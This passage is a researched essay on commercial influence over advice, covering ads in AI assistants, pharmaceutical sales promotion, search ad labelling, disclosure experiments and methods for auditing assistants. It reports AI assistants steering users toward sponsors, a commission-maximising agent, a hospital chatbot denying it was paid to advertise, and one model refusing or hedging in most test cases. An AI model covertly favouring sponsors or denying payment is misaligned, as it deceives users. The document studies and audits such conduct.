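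A training score can give a more precise warning. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, describe a Microsoft system that chooses ads to show with an assistant's answers but doesn't write the answers. They trained it to choose relevant and varied ads, with no reward for sales. One part of the system decides whether to show any ads, and its training score penalises an unwanted ad more than a missed opportunity:

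| | System shows ads | System shows no ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ads suit the conversation | +1 | −1 |
| Ads don't suit the conversation | −2 | +1 |

If p is the chance that ads suit the conversation, showing them gets the higher score on average when:

p − 2(1 − p) > (1 − p) − p, or p > 0.6

If Microsoft cut the penalty for an unwanted ad from 2 to 1, the system would learn to show ads whenever p was above 0.5. Someone with access to the score could see that change immediately, but users might notice only slightly more ads.

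### What sales representatives left out

*Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety* (Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues, 2013) measured how often drug companies' representatives told doctors about harms. The study's 255 doctors, from Montreal, Vancouver, Sacramento and Toulouse, filled in a questionnaire about each drug promoted to them. A representative gave "minimally adequate safety information" only by mentioning at least one approved use, one common side effect, one serious side effect and one reason not to give the drug to certain patients. The representative also had to avoid promoting unapproved uses or calling the drug safe without qualification.

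Only about 29 of the 1,692 promotions (1.7%) met this standard. Representatives mentioned serious side effects in 5–6% of promotions, although 45% of promotions were for drugs with an official US warning about serious risks. Doctors still rated the scientific information good or excellent in 54% of promotions and said they were ready to prescribe the drug in 64%.

Auditors who count all mentions of harm equally may miss that an advisor is leaving out the serious ones. Sales representatives in Toulouse, France, gave some information about harm in 61% of promotions, compared with 34% in the two Canadian cities and 39% in Sacramento. But they mentioned serious harms as rarely as those in the other cities and made more unqualified claims of safety, according to Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014). An assistant could similarly mention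 a drug's mild side effects and leave out the dangerous ones.

Mistakes can also be a sign if they all favour the same product. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* describes studies of sales presentations in five countries, in which inaccurate information consistently favoured the promoted drug. A careless but impartial advisor would make some mistakes that helped the product and some that hurt it. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the sponsor, the chance of ten in a row helping it would be about one in a thousand.

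### How Google's ad labels changed

Brin and Page warned about hidden commercial influence on search before Google was a business. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they wrote that one of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a company that sold phone ads on its search engine would struggle to justify this result to its advertisers, and they expected ad-funded search engines to be biased against users' needs.

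Brin and Page also predicted that subtle bias would last. They thought it would be very hard to detect if a search engine slightly raised the ranking of "friendly" companies and lowered that of their competitors. In contrast, OpenText's reported sale of top places caused an uproar, and it didn't survive as a search engine.

By 2020, ads brought in $147 billion of the $183 billion in revenue at Google's parent company, according to Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), in *Google Search Results*. That doesn't show that Google biased its unpaid results. The labels on its ads are easier to follow, and Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* records most of the changes up to 2020:

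| Date | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | A shaded background, mostly yellow |
| 2014 | A small yellow "Ad" label and no shading |
| 2016 | A green label that matched the web addresses |
| 2017 | Green letters with a thin green border |
| 2019 on phones, 2020 on computers | Black letters with no border, in the same position as the icons beside unpaid results |
| 2022 | A bold black "Sponsored" label on its own line |
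| Later | A larger "Sponsored results" label that stays visible as people scroll |

In June 2013 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, asked search engines to mark ads with more prominent shading, a clear border or both. Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* reports that almost all the shading instead disappeared over the next couple of years. Google said in 2016 that it wanted fewer colours so that people could take in the page more easily. When it brought the black ad label to computers in 2020, people complained that ads and unpaid results looked too similar, and Google almost immediately backtracked and tried other designs.

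Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label* describes Google's 2022 ad label as more prominent than the previous one, and Google later added a button that hides text ads. So labels don't always become fainter as a company earns more from advertising.

### Did people recognise the ads?

In a 2005 American survey, only 38% of search engine users knew that some results were paid, and 47% of those, or about 18% of all users, said they could always tell which ones. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), who cite the survey in *Advertising Disclosures*, tested whether more clearly worded labels would help. They asked people to research mattresses and cancer treatments in a browser window that secretly changed the labels on real search results.

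People who saw the label "Paid Advertisement" clicked on 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored link", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ad". The "Paid Advertisement" label had the most effect on people with little education or online experience. People who saw it also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. If clearer labels reduce ad clicks by a quarter, search engine companies have a strong reason to avoid them.

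Edelman disclosed in *Labels and Disclosures in Search Advertising* that he consulted for companies that competed with Google. But other researchers have also found that people struggle to recognise ads. *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), a study of a representative sample of German internet users, found that many couldn't reliably tell ads from unpaid results.

In *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2016), Sahni and Nair varied how clearly a mobile restaurant-search service disclosed its ads to more than 200,000 users. They found little sign that typical ads tricked people. Advertisers benefited mainly because people saw an ad and later clicked on the restaurant's unpaid listing. Clear labels may therefore do little harm to advertisers when people can judge the product for themselves, as they often can with a restaurant.

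A label's size is a poor measure of how well it works. Google's 2010 "Ads" label covered about a quarter of the area of the "Sponsored links" label it replaced, but the word was clearer, and Edelman and Gilchrist found no significant difference between the two wordings. Testing what people notice is better. Ai and colleagues showed people two versions of an assistant's answer and asked which ad was easier to see. Researchers could do the same with screenshots of ChatGPT from different months. If the ads were equally visible, people would pick each screenshot about half the time.

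### Asking the same question with and without the sponsor

A paired audit tests the advice itself. The auditor asks an assistant the same questions with and without a commercial element, such as an ad or an instruction to favour a sponsor, and keeps everything else the same. Each question starts a new conversation, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. The auditor then compares how often the assistant recommends the sponsor's product in the two sets of answers.

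Shryock (2026) describes a test in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* in which researchers gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by doctors. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

An auditor needs enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a change of a given size. If the sponsor's share is p₁ without the ad and p₂ with it, the number of answers needed in each arm is roughly:

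n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For a rise from 35% to 47.6%, and for a much smaller one from 35% to 37%:

7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126² = 236

7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2331) / 0.02² = 9,039

So the auditor needs about 240 answers in each arm to detect the larger change and about 9,000 to detect the smaller one. The answers must also be independent. Asking about the same 33 cases eight times each produces 264 answers, but the auditor learns about only 33 cases.

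Pairing can greatly reduce these numbers if the assistant answers consistently. Suppose adding the ad changes the result for only 4% of questions, 3% in the sponsor's favour and 1% against it. The sponsor's share again rises by two points, but the auditor now needs only about 780 pairs. If the assistant's answers vary so much that paired answers are no more alike than unpaired ones, the auditor still needs about 9,000 pairs.

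### TourMart's simulated travellers

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, designed a paired audit for AI travel agents that earn commission. A company's sales figures can't reveal this kind of steering, because sales may rise whether the agent recommends better trips or pushes worse ones. TourMart shows the same simulated traveller the same trip twice, with different messages:

1. A language model that has instructions to maximise commission writes a message recommending the trip.
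2. A fixed template gives only the recommendation, price, commission rate and extras.
3. A second model plays the traveller and scores how well the trip seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels.
4. A fixed formula combines those scores with the trip's price and value to decide whether the traveller accepts.

For a traveller with a budget of $2,000, raising the fit score by 0.5 adds $30 to the trip's apparent value:

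0.03 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $30

This matters only when the traveller might either accept or refuse, so Liu tested 143 borderline cases. With the model Qwen-14B playing the traveller, it accepted the trip only after the commission message in 12 cases and only after the template in one. The difference was 11 in 143, or 7.7 percentage points. If both messages worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

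Liu suggests that a company could report this result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 traveller sessions. That would be misleading unless the company also said that the travellers were simulated and the cases borderline. The model that wrote the messages also failed one of TourMart's quality checks because it refused or hedged in 55.9% of them, above the limit of 20%.

The template isn't a neutral comparison either. Llama, another model that played the traveller, gave the template's trips an average fit score of 0.60, while Qwen gave them 0.01. Any friendly message might also do better than a bare list of facts, even without a commission. A better comparison would use a message from the same model, instructed to serve the traveller. Liu wrote such instructions but didn't use them in the paired test. Because the trip stays the same, the test also can't detect an agent that steers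 people by choosing a more profitable trip.

### Why a slow change is hard to catch

Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsor in 35% of answers, and that share rises by two percentage points a month. An auditor who compares 240 answers from each month with 240 from the month before has only about a 7% chance of detecting the first rise, barely more than the 5% risk of a false alarm. After six months the share reaches 47%, and comparing about 260 answers from that month with 260 from the start would be enough to detect the full increase. The auditor can make that comparison only if they kept the original answers or can still use the original version of the assistant.

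Outsiders often can't switch off a payment or bring back a version that the operator has withdrawn. Comparing new answers with old ones helps, but the model and the web pages it reads may have changed since for reasons unrelated to the payment. Comparing ChatGPT's free plan with its ad-free plans has a similar problem if the plans use different models.

The lack of a neutral comparison may be a bigger obstacle than the number of questions. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search-marketing company SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25–30% of commercial ones. With a neutral comparison, an audit of that size could detect even a two-point change in recommendations. Other research, including *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), has studied who gets the ads. But counting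 ads, or the people who see them, doesn't show whether payment has changed the answers.

### Which signs give false alarms?

Frequent testing produces false alarms by itself. If nothing changes and an auditor runs 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Half of these false alarms would show an apparent bias against the sponsor, but an auditor might not publish those. Auditors could reduce the risk of misleading results by choosing the questions and the measure in advance and repeating any test that raises an alarm.

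Rising revenue is an unreliable sign too. Zuo and colleagues' system was trained to favor relevance and variety, yet it raised a standard measure of ad revenue by 22% in a live test. Misplaced ads don't necessarily mean more persuasion either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes a problem that could come from poor matching, and an irrelevant ad probably persuades few people.

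An assistant may mention a famous brand frequently because many web pages praise it. It may also leave out harms because its answers are short, or favour one kind of care because its developer fears lawsuits. Researchers suspected this last cause in the case of the hospital chatbot in Sichuan. Asking the assistant whether anyone has paid may not help. One person in Tang and colleagues' experiment complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Auditors can rule out some of these explanations by also asking about a competing product. Short answers can't explain why an assistant stops mentioning a sponsored drug's serious harms when the advertising begins but still lists those of a competing drug.

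## Which limits on drug promotion worked?

Prescribing changed most clearly when teaching hospitals strictly limited gifts and visits from sales representatives, and when trained educators with nothing to sell visited doctors. State gift bans probably had some effect too. Public registers of drug companies' payments have made little difference to prescribing, and there is even less evidence that the industry's voluntary codes have changed it.

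### Voluntary codes

A drug company that stops buying doctors lunch may lose sales to rivals that continue. An industry code avoids this problem if every company stops at once. But the companies decide what to give up. The American industry gave up branded mugs and pens in 2009 and kept buying doctors meals.

Codes that require companies to publish their payments have gaps too. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) describes an Australian code that binds only members of the trade association and depends on doctors' consent. Japanese companies publish payments on their own websites, with no central database, so finding one doctor's total means searching each company's site.

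A charter introduced in France in 2004 required sales representatives to give doctors approved product information. Brax and colleagues cite a report by the French national health authority that found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise. Usually only the doctor hears what a representative says. In the sales visits that Mintzes and others studied, representatives in Toulouse mentioned serious harms as rarely as representatives in North America did.

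### Public registers of payments

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act created Open Payments, a public database of American drug companies' payments to doctors. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to $1.15 million. In theory, such a database could make patients wary of doctors who take a lot of money, embarrass those doctors, or make companies more cautious about paying them.

The law expanded in 2021 to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared their prescribing with that of doctors, whose payments were already public, using 10.1 billion Medicare prescription claims from 1.25 million clinicians between 2016 and 2022. After the expansion, the generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions was 0.23 percentage points higher than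 expected from the comparison with doctors (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). That is 23 more generic prescriptions in every 10,000, which Nadeem and colleagues consider too few to matter clinically.

Even this small effect depends on a statistical adjustment. Before any adjustment, the newly covered clinicians' generic share rose from 85.00% to 87.27%, and doctors' rose from 82.68% to 85.26%:

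(87.27 − 85.00) − (85.26 − 82.68) = −0.31 percentage points

So the newly covered group increased its generic prescribing by less than doctors did. The two groups were already on slightly different trends, and the estimated effect became positive when Nadeem and colleagues allowed for this. The study is therefore good evidence that any benefit from the register was small, and only weak evidence that there was one. Generic prescribing was already common, which left little room for improvement. Earlier studies linked the law's original introduction to fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain types of drug and in certain areas.

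### Why disclosure can backfire

Patients have to check a register themselves. An advisor could instead disclose a conflict of interest directly to the person they are advising, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can leave the person worse off.

They asked 147 students to play a game about the value of coins in six jars. Some were advisors, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who got an advisor's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the groups with this conflict of interest saw a note in large type that disclosed it. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the average results:

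| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

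Estimators became more sceptical when they knew about the conflict of interest. Without disclosure, their average guess was $3.35 below the advisors' average suggestion. With disclosure, it was $6.02 below, a difference of $2.67. But disclosure led advisors to raise their suggestions by $4.00, which more than offset the extra scepticism.

The jars held $18.16 on average, though, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, and inflated advice happened to correct for this. The errors were still larger because individual guesses were often far too high or far too low, but these cancelled out in the average.

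A follow-up experiment with 261 people dealt with this problem by using house prices, which advisors could judge better. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four rounds, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose it and $255,394 when they did. Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

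*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) gives two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisors may feel less guilty because they have warned the other person, or they may expect that person to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate. The person advised may also feel pressure to go along, because refusing would look like an accusation.

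Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisors have a reputation to protect, when people can punish bad advice, or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker reply that the advisors in those experiments were mostly telling detectable lies. A doctor who chooses the sponsor's drug from two reasonable options isn't lying, and may sincerely believe it's better. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that disclosure protects patients when both drugs are reasonable choices, but the same experiments suggest that disclosure can help when someone can check the advice afterwards.

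### State disclosure laws and gift bans

A gift ban prohibits payments that a disclosure law would only require companies to report. Several states required disclosure before the federal government did, and some of them also banned gifts, which has let researchers compare the two approaches.

Cheng and colleagues studied whether state laws in Massachusetts, Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia had reduced what four large drug companies spent on doctors' meals and travel. They reasoned that if a state's law had already reduced these payments, the federal law would reduce them less there than in a similar state without such a law. After the federal law took effect, travel payments in Maryland, which had no such law, fell by 44% relative to those in Massachusetts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the Massachusetts law. They found no significant effect on meals in Massachusetts,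 or on meals or travel in the other three states.

According to one analysis, disclosure laws work only when they are comprehensive, public and enforced. The Massachusetts law required companies to report individual payments of $50 or more, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Maine published only totals, and West Virginia had no defined way to enforce its law.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Each estimate compares only two states over four years. The travel estimate for Minnesota (51%), which had a weak law, was larger than the one for Massachusetts, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Massachusetts also banned gifts, so its results don't isolate the effect of disclosure.

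The best evidence for gift bans comes from King and Bearman, who, according to Cheng and colleagues, found that bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* also reports that gift restrictions had the larger effect. Research on Massachusetts is less consistent. Guo and others found that doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs but also fewer generics, which is hard to explain if the law worked by moving doctors to cheaper drugs. Chao and Larkin found that the reductions were concentrated among doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs.

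Slower uptake isn't always good for patients, since some new drugs are real improvements.

### Hospital limits on sales visits

Hospitals can restrict what drug sales representatives do on their premises. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that introduced such restrictions between 2006 and 2012. It used 16 million prescriptions for eight types of drug to compare 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors who had no such restrictions.

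Before the limits, a drug that representatives promoted made up an average of 19.3% of a doctor's prescriptions for drugs of its type. Under the limits, this share fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or nearly 9% of the original share. The average share of drugs that representatives didn't promote rose by 0.84 percentage points.

The effect varied by type of drug. I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017) reports that promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder each lost more than five points. Those for depression, high blood pressure and high cholesterol lost between 0.84 and 2.32 points. Diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no significant change.

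Strict policies seem to have worked best. Eleven hospitals limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, but at only one of the other eight hospitals, which didn't do all three. If strictness made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Counting significant results can mislead, because the same change is easier to detect at a hospital with more doctors. But a recent review of opioid prescribing, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, also reports that significant reductions occurred mainly where hospitals had comprehensive restrictions.

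In Rea (2017), *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, Larkin says none of the 19 strict hospitals completely barred visits from drug representatives, and the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. He suggests the gifts themselves may therefore influence doctors. That's plausible, but the strict hospitals adopted several limits together, so the study can't separate their effects.

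The policies weren't randomly assigned either, so a hospital that limits sales visits might also encourage its doctors to prescribe generics. Larkin acknowledges that the study can't definitively prove cause and effect, although *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes the study as showing a direct causal link.

Few institutions have completely banned promotional visits by drug sales representatives. In 2014, only nine of 160 American medical schools met the standard for sales representatives in *The updated AMSA scorecard of conflict-of-interest policies*, which called for such a ban. Staff may not know the rules that do exist. In *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's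 policies.

Restrictions also remove a source of news about drugs. Psychiatric News (2017) quotes an editorial in which Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that restricting contact with the industry could be risky if nothing replaced the education it offers. Salesmen filled a similar gap after the war.

### Visits from educators with nothing to sell

Academic detailing fills that gap by borrowing the sales visit. A pharmacist, doctor or nurse with no financial ties to the drug industry visits doctors to improve their prescribing. Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, describe how to run such a programme:

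1. Choose a specific problem, such as an overused painkiller, and find the doctors who prescribe it most.
2. Interview doctors to learn why they prescribe it. Evidence about the drug won't help much if they prescribe it because patients ask for it.
3. Train the visitors. In one programme, pharmacists studied a manual, had about two days of formal training, and watched videos of a former sales representative dealing with hostile, indifferent and receptive doctors.
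4. Visit the doctor, ask about current practice, acknowledge arguments on both sides and repeat a few main points. Offer a practical alternative, such as a leaflet that "prescribes" walks for patients with poor circulation.
5. Return to discuss how the change went and encourage the doctor to keep it up.

Avorn and Soumerai published the first randomised trial in 1983. Pharmacists visited doctors in four states to discourage inappropriate use of an antibiotic, the painkiller propoxyphene, and drugs meant to improve blood flow to the brain. Of the doctors selected for visits, 92% agreed. After two short visits, they prescribed 14% less of the targeted drugs than the control group. Soumerai and Avorn later estimated that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it cost. A second visit roughly doubled the change in prescribing. In most research, printed materials sent without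 a visit had little or no effect.

Avorn and Soumerai developed the method they were testing, so later trials by other people matter more. A 2007 Cochrane review, which pooled trials of such visits, found a median improvement in prescribing of 4.8 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 3.0 and 6.5. WordDisk's *Academic detailing* also puts the usual improvement at about 5%. That may look much weaker than the 14% in the first trial, but the two figures measure different things. If doctors made the wrong choice 36% of the time, a five-point improvement would cut wrong choices by 14%:

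5 / 36 = 0.14

Visits don't always work, as the Canadian trial on antibiotics for ear infections showed.

Academic detailers also persuade. They want doctors to prescribe less of a particular drug, and they use many of the same techniques as sales representatives. The main difference is who sends them, so a programme's independence depends on who chooses its messages. A health insurer, for example, might pay for visits because it wants cheaper prescriptions, and Soumerai and Avorn acknowledge that high quality and low cost can conflict.

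Funding is the other weakness. In Harvard Magazine's *"Unsales" Pitches*, Avorn says that government agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Canada adopted the method, but it spread more slowly in the United States because improving prescribing is nobody's job there. Avorn argues in a more recent piece about competition from AI that human educators have lasting values, whereas whoever controls an algorithm can rewrite a few lines of code to serve another agenda.

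### A limit that the Supreme Court struck down

Drug sales representatives used prescription records to target doctors. New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont tried to restrict this by limiting the sale or use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but left them available for other purposes, such as research. The states hoped that making sales visits less effective would lead doctors to prescribe more generics.

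Data companies sued, arguing that the laws restricted free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.*, one federal appeals court upheld the New Hampshire and Maine laws, likening the data to a commodity such as beef jerky, while another struck down Vermont's. The Supreme Court also ruled against Vermont in 2011, by 6–3, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*.

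Under the usual test for commercial speech, a restriction must directly advance a substantial government interest and burden speech no more than necessary. The Supreme Court applied closer scrutiny because Vermont's law singled out drug marketing as a subject and drug marketers as speakers. But the Court said the law would also fail the usual test, because it did little for doctors' privacy when many other people could still use the records. It added that Vermont could not restrict marketing for being too effective, because "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". Three justices dissented and would have upheld the law under the usual test.

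The ruling makes it hard for American states to limit truthful marketing just because it is effective. A state can still run its own campaign for generics and use prescription records to target it, which is close to academic detailing. A privacy law that restricted nearly all uses of the records would also be more likely to survive a court challenge. The ruling doesn't protect deceptive advertising, and a gift ban is probably easier to defend because it doesn't limit what companies tell doctors. The ruling's reasoning could also make it hard for a state to defend a law that stopped AI companies from using conversations to target ads but allowed every other use.

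We don't know whether Vermont's approach would have changed prescribing. It depended on less data leading to weaker sales pitches, and weaker pitches leading to cheaper prescriptions.

### Ranking the measures

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Academic detailing | Randomised trials | Prescribing improved, typically by about five points |
| 2 | Strict hospital limits on gifts and visits | Before-and-after comparison with similar doctors | Doctors prescribed fewer promoted drugs |
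| 3 | State gift bans | Comparisons between states | New drugs spread more slowly |
| 4 | Public registers | Nationwide before-and-after comparison | Payments became public; prescribing hardly changed |
| 5 | Voluntary codes | Mostly descriptions of the rules | Companies gave up some gifts and reported some payments |
| Unranked | Limits on marketers' use of prescription records | None on prescribing | Unknown |

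The table ranks the measures by how sure we can be that they changed prescribing, not by how large their effects were. Hospital limits might do more than academic detailing if hospitals stopped sales visits altogether, but the 19 hospitals in Larkin and colleagues' study didn't try that. Personal disclosure isn't in the table because the experiments on it used coin jars and house prices, not prescriptions.

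Registers are more useful than their rank suggests, because much of the case for stricter limits rests on research that used their data.

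## Which safeguards for AI assistants have been tested, and how did they do?

No safeguard for AI assistants appears to have been tested as rigorously as academic detailing was, in trials where educators with nothing to sell visited doctors. OpenAI runs ChatGPT's ads on separate systems from its answers, but outsiders have confirmed only the separation visible on the screen. Anthropic sells no ads in Claude, though little besides its own promise keeps it from starting. Researchers have tested some other safeguards in experiments, with mixed results.

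| Safeguard | Kind of test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for ads and answers | Partial, in ChatGPT | Ads appear outside the answer; any effect on the answer itself is unknown |
| No ads in sensitive conversations | Partial, in ChatGPT | Ads are common on commercial healthcare questions; nobody has checked personal ones |
| No ads at all | In use in Claude, without a test of the advice | The promise still stood in November 2026 |
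| Written rules for models | Experiments | Models often promoted a sponsor when the operator asked |
| Auctions that screen ads for quality | Experiments | Answers stayed closer to the ad-free version than under an earlier design |
| Advertising law | An audit of TikTok, not of assistants | Under-18s saw few formal ads, but also saw poorly disclosed ones |
| Duty of loyalty to users | Indirect evidence only | Doctors owe patients a similar duty, and free meals still affect their prescribing |
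| Publicly funded assistants | Indirect evidence only | Academic detailing gives some grounds for hope |

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI described the system that chooses ChatGPT's ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it works like this:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses these to look up ads that might match.
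2. A language model trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, manage campaign budgets and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price. The language model decides neither.
5. A last check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
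6. The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

The model that answers the user takes no part in choosing ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, it can't see the ad by default, so an advertiser can't get a more favorable answer by raising its bid. The advertiser can't see the conversation either. OpenAI's Asad Awan told aiadeconomy, in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, that the company makes every decision about which ad to show and doesn't let outside firms bid in real time.

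This design rules out the simplest kind of commercial steering, in which a payment changes an answer as the model writes it. But the ad system can still read ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT suggests buying a treadmill, treadmill ads become a better match for the conversation. OpenAI could therefore earn more from answers that encourage people to buy things, even if no advertiser has influenced those answers.

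Running ads on a separate system also doesn't protect the model's training. OpenAI could reward the model for sales during training, or keep whichever version of ChatGPT brought in more ad revenue, without any visible change to the ad system. A smaller gap is that a user can press a button to show ChatGPT an ad and ask about it, and that chat can inform later answers if the user lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

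The separation may also get harder to maintain as the ads change. OpenAI is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and Awan expects the way ads are matched to conversations to evolve as formats become "more native".

OpenAI's five advertising principles cover some of what the design leaves open. The first four say that ads should support wider access to AI, ads shouldn't influence answers, conversations should stay private from advertisers, and users should have control over ads and a way to avoid them. Under the fifth, on long-term value, OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and adds, "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." That is hard to reconcile with the December memo that made revenue the company's guiding goal.

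### Can outsiders check the separation?

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. This is evidence that the ads weren't driving people away. It can't show that the answers stayed independent, because people who don't notice that an answer is steering them have no reason to lose trust.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked answers to favour a product unless they have access to its training data or fine-tuning. That is true of a single user with a single answer, but researchers could detect a shift in recommendations without that access, by running a paired audit or by asking the same questions before and after an advertising campaign. Access would help them explain the shift and detect smaller ones.

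Outside researchers have so far mostly studied the ads themselves. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, an audit by Emma Lurie and others used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. If ads start to affect advice, lower-income users, who have the least money to waste, may be the most exposed.

### Which conversations stay free of ads?

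When OpenAI launched its ads in February, it said they couldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Two months later it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026).

The November version of OpenAI's policy still keeps ads out of many personal conversations, including those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Someone who writes that their mother has cancer, for example, shouldn't see an ad. The policy also excludes conversations about grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But a passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily keep ads out, so someone who asks which blood pressure monitor to buy might see one.

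OpenAI has also begun accepting more kinds of advertisers. US lawyers have been able to advertise since August. Approved US health companies can promote supplements, medical tests, hospitals and "disease awareness campaigns". These campaigns can help people, but they can also amplify a problem.

In July, SE Ranking tested 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 28.7% of those it classed as healthcare, compared with 25.9% overall, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Search Engine Journal points out that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries, not people's accounts of their own illnesses. To test whether it did, researchers would need to write realistic personal conversations and count the ads.

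In the same data, about 14% of the ads were no more relevant to the user's prompt than to a random one. For news and politics, the figure was 54%.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a changelog, which lets anyone see when a rule loosened. It has been less careful with its launch announcement, which it updated three times, most recently in August, without changing the original wording about regulated topics. A user who read only the announcement would think the protection was broader than it is.

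### Refusing to sell ads

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* lists three promises Anthropic has made about Claude: users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and Claude won't include third-party product placements that the user didn't ask for.

Those promises still stood in late 2026. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing contained no plan to sell ads, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company continued to rule them out, but that the listing and its large financial commitments could test its position. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing:

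$269 billion / (2 × $16.3 billion) = 8.3 years of revenue

Anthropic's revenue may grow fast enough to make that manageable. If it doesn't, new shareholders will want to know why the company is turning advertisers away.

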